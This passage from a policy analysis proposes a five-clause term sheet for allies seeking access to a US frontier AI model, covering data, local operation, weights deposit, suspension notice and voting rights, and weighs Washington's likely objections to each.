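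If officials gave the model long tasks to carry out by itself, they might use ten times as many tokens, and the ally would need 35,000 processors. That is more than the 27,500 or so planned for Noetra, the Japanese robotics project. The ally would need to have the processors in place before any cutoff, because Washington could stop chip exports on the same day it stopped the model.

Even 35,000 processors would be far fewer than a new frontier model takes to develop. Leicht guesses that a rival project would need about three million advanced chips over four years. The ally could keep using the deposited model, but it could do little by itself to stop the gap with newer models from growing.

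### A five-clause term sheet

An ally could turn these protections into the following term sheet. A clause survives a disclosure order if the American side still cannot hand over what the clause protects after obeying the order. It survives a stop order if the ally can still use the model. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Draft wording | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The partner's prompts, outputs and support records stay on machines that the partner controls in its own territory. Only the partner holds the keys. The project may not train on this material without written consent. | Disclosure order |
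| Operations | An agency or company under the partner's law runs the model on the partner's machines. Project staff have no remote log-in, and only the operator can install updates. | Both, for the installed version |
| Access | The partner receives the most capable model that any US civilian agency uses, within 30 days of that agency. The project deposits the weights every six months, and the partner may keep using them if deliveries stop. | Stop order, for the deposited version |
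| Notice before suspension | The United States gives 90 days' notice, with reasons, before suspending access. It may suspend at once over a safety flaw if it also suspends American users. After 14 days, a majority of partners must agree to any extension. | Neither |
| Voice in decisions | Two-thirds of the founding governments must approve major training runs, the model's values, its general release and any change to these clauses. | Neither |

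The first three clauses remain effective because the partner has the machines, the keys or the weights. If the project ran the model in Virginia and only promised to follow the same wording, either kind of order would override all three.

**Data.** American officials would object that they could not detect misuse, such as somebody in a partner's ministry using the model to design a pathogen or collecting its answers to train a rival model. To address this, the partner could run the misuse filters itself, report serious incidents and let joint inspectors test the filters on site without taking any prompts away. Washington might also object, though it would be less likely to say so in public, that the data clause would deprive its intelligence agencies of a useful source.

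**Operations.** Washington would worry that a foreign operator might let the weights be stolen or remove the safety limits. Under AUKUS, the United States already lets approved British and Australian organisations receive sensitive military technology, and approving AI operators in the same way would partly address this worry. The United States could also threaten to cut off an operator's other American supplies if the operator ran the model after a stop order. A state agency would be a safer choice than a company with a large American business because it would be less exposed to that threat.

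**Access.** The United States would pay most of the cost and would not want to give up its lead, particularly in cyberattack. The clause already leaves out models that only the American military or intelligence agencies use. Washington would probably also want a list of exclusions, like the one for AUKUS. The partner should insist that the list name specific capabilities, because a right to exclude whole models would let Washington always withhold the best one.

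**Notice before suspension.** A strong objection to requiring 90 days' notice is that nobody should have to wait that long to switch off a model that testers find is helping criminals break into hospitals. The draft therefore allows an immediate suspension if it also applies to Americans. The June 2026 order would have broken the clause on the first day because it was directed only at foreign nationals. If the government had suspended access for everyone from the start, it would have needed the partners' consent for the last four of the order's 18 days.

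The notice clause fails under either order because a president could ignore it. It would be stronger if Congress also wrote the 90-day notice period into export-control law, because a company that received a sudden order could then ask a judge to block the order. Allies would still depend on the company to sue and on the judge to act quickly.

**Voice in decisions.** Washington would object that foreigners should not have a veto over American national security, and that committees would slow the project while China caught up. The draft clause follows Forethought and limits partners' votes to a few major decisions, but American negotiators would probably still try to remove training runs from the list.

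Voting rights may be among the easier of the five clauses for Washington to concede in some form, because a partner's vote cannot keep the model running after a stop order. An ally would probably lose by giving up the weights deposit in exchange for more votes.
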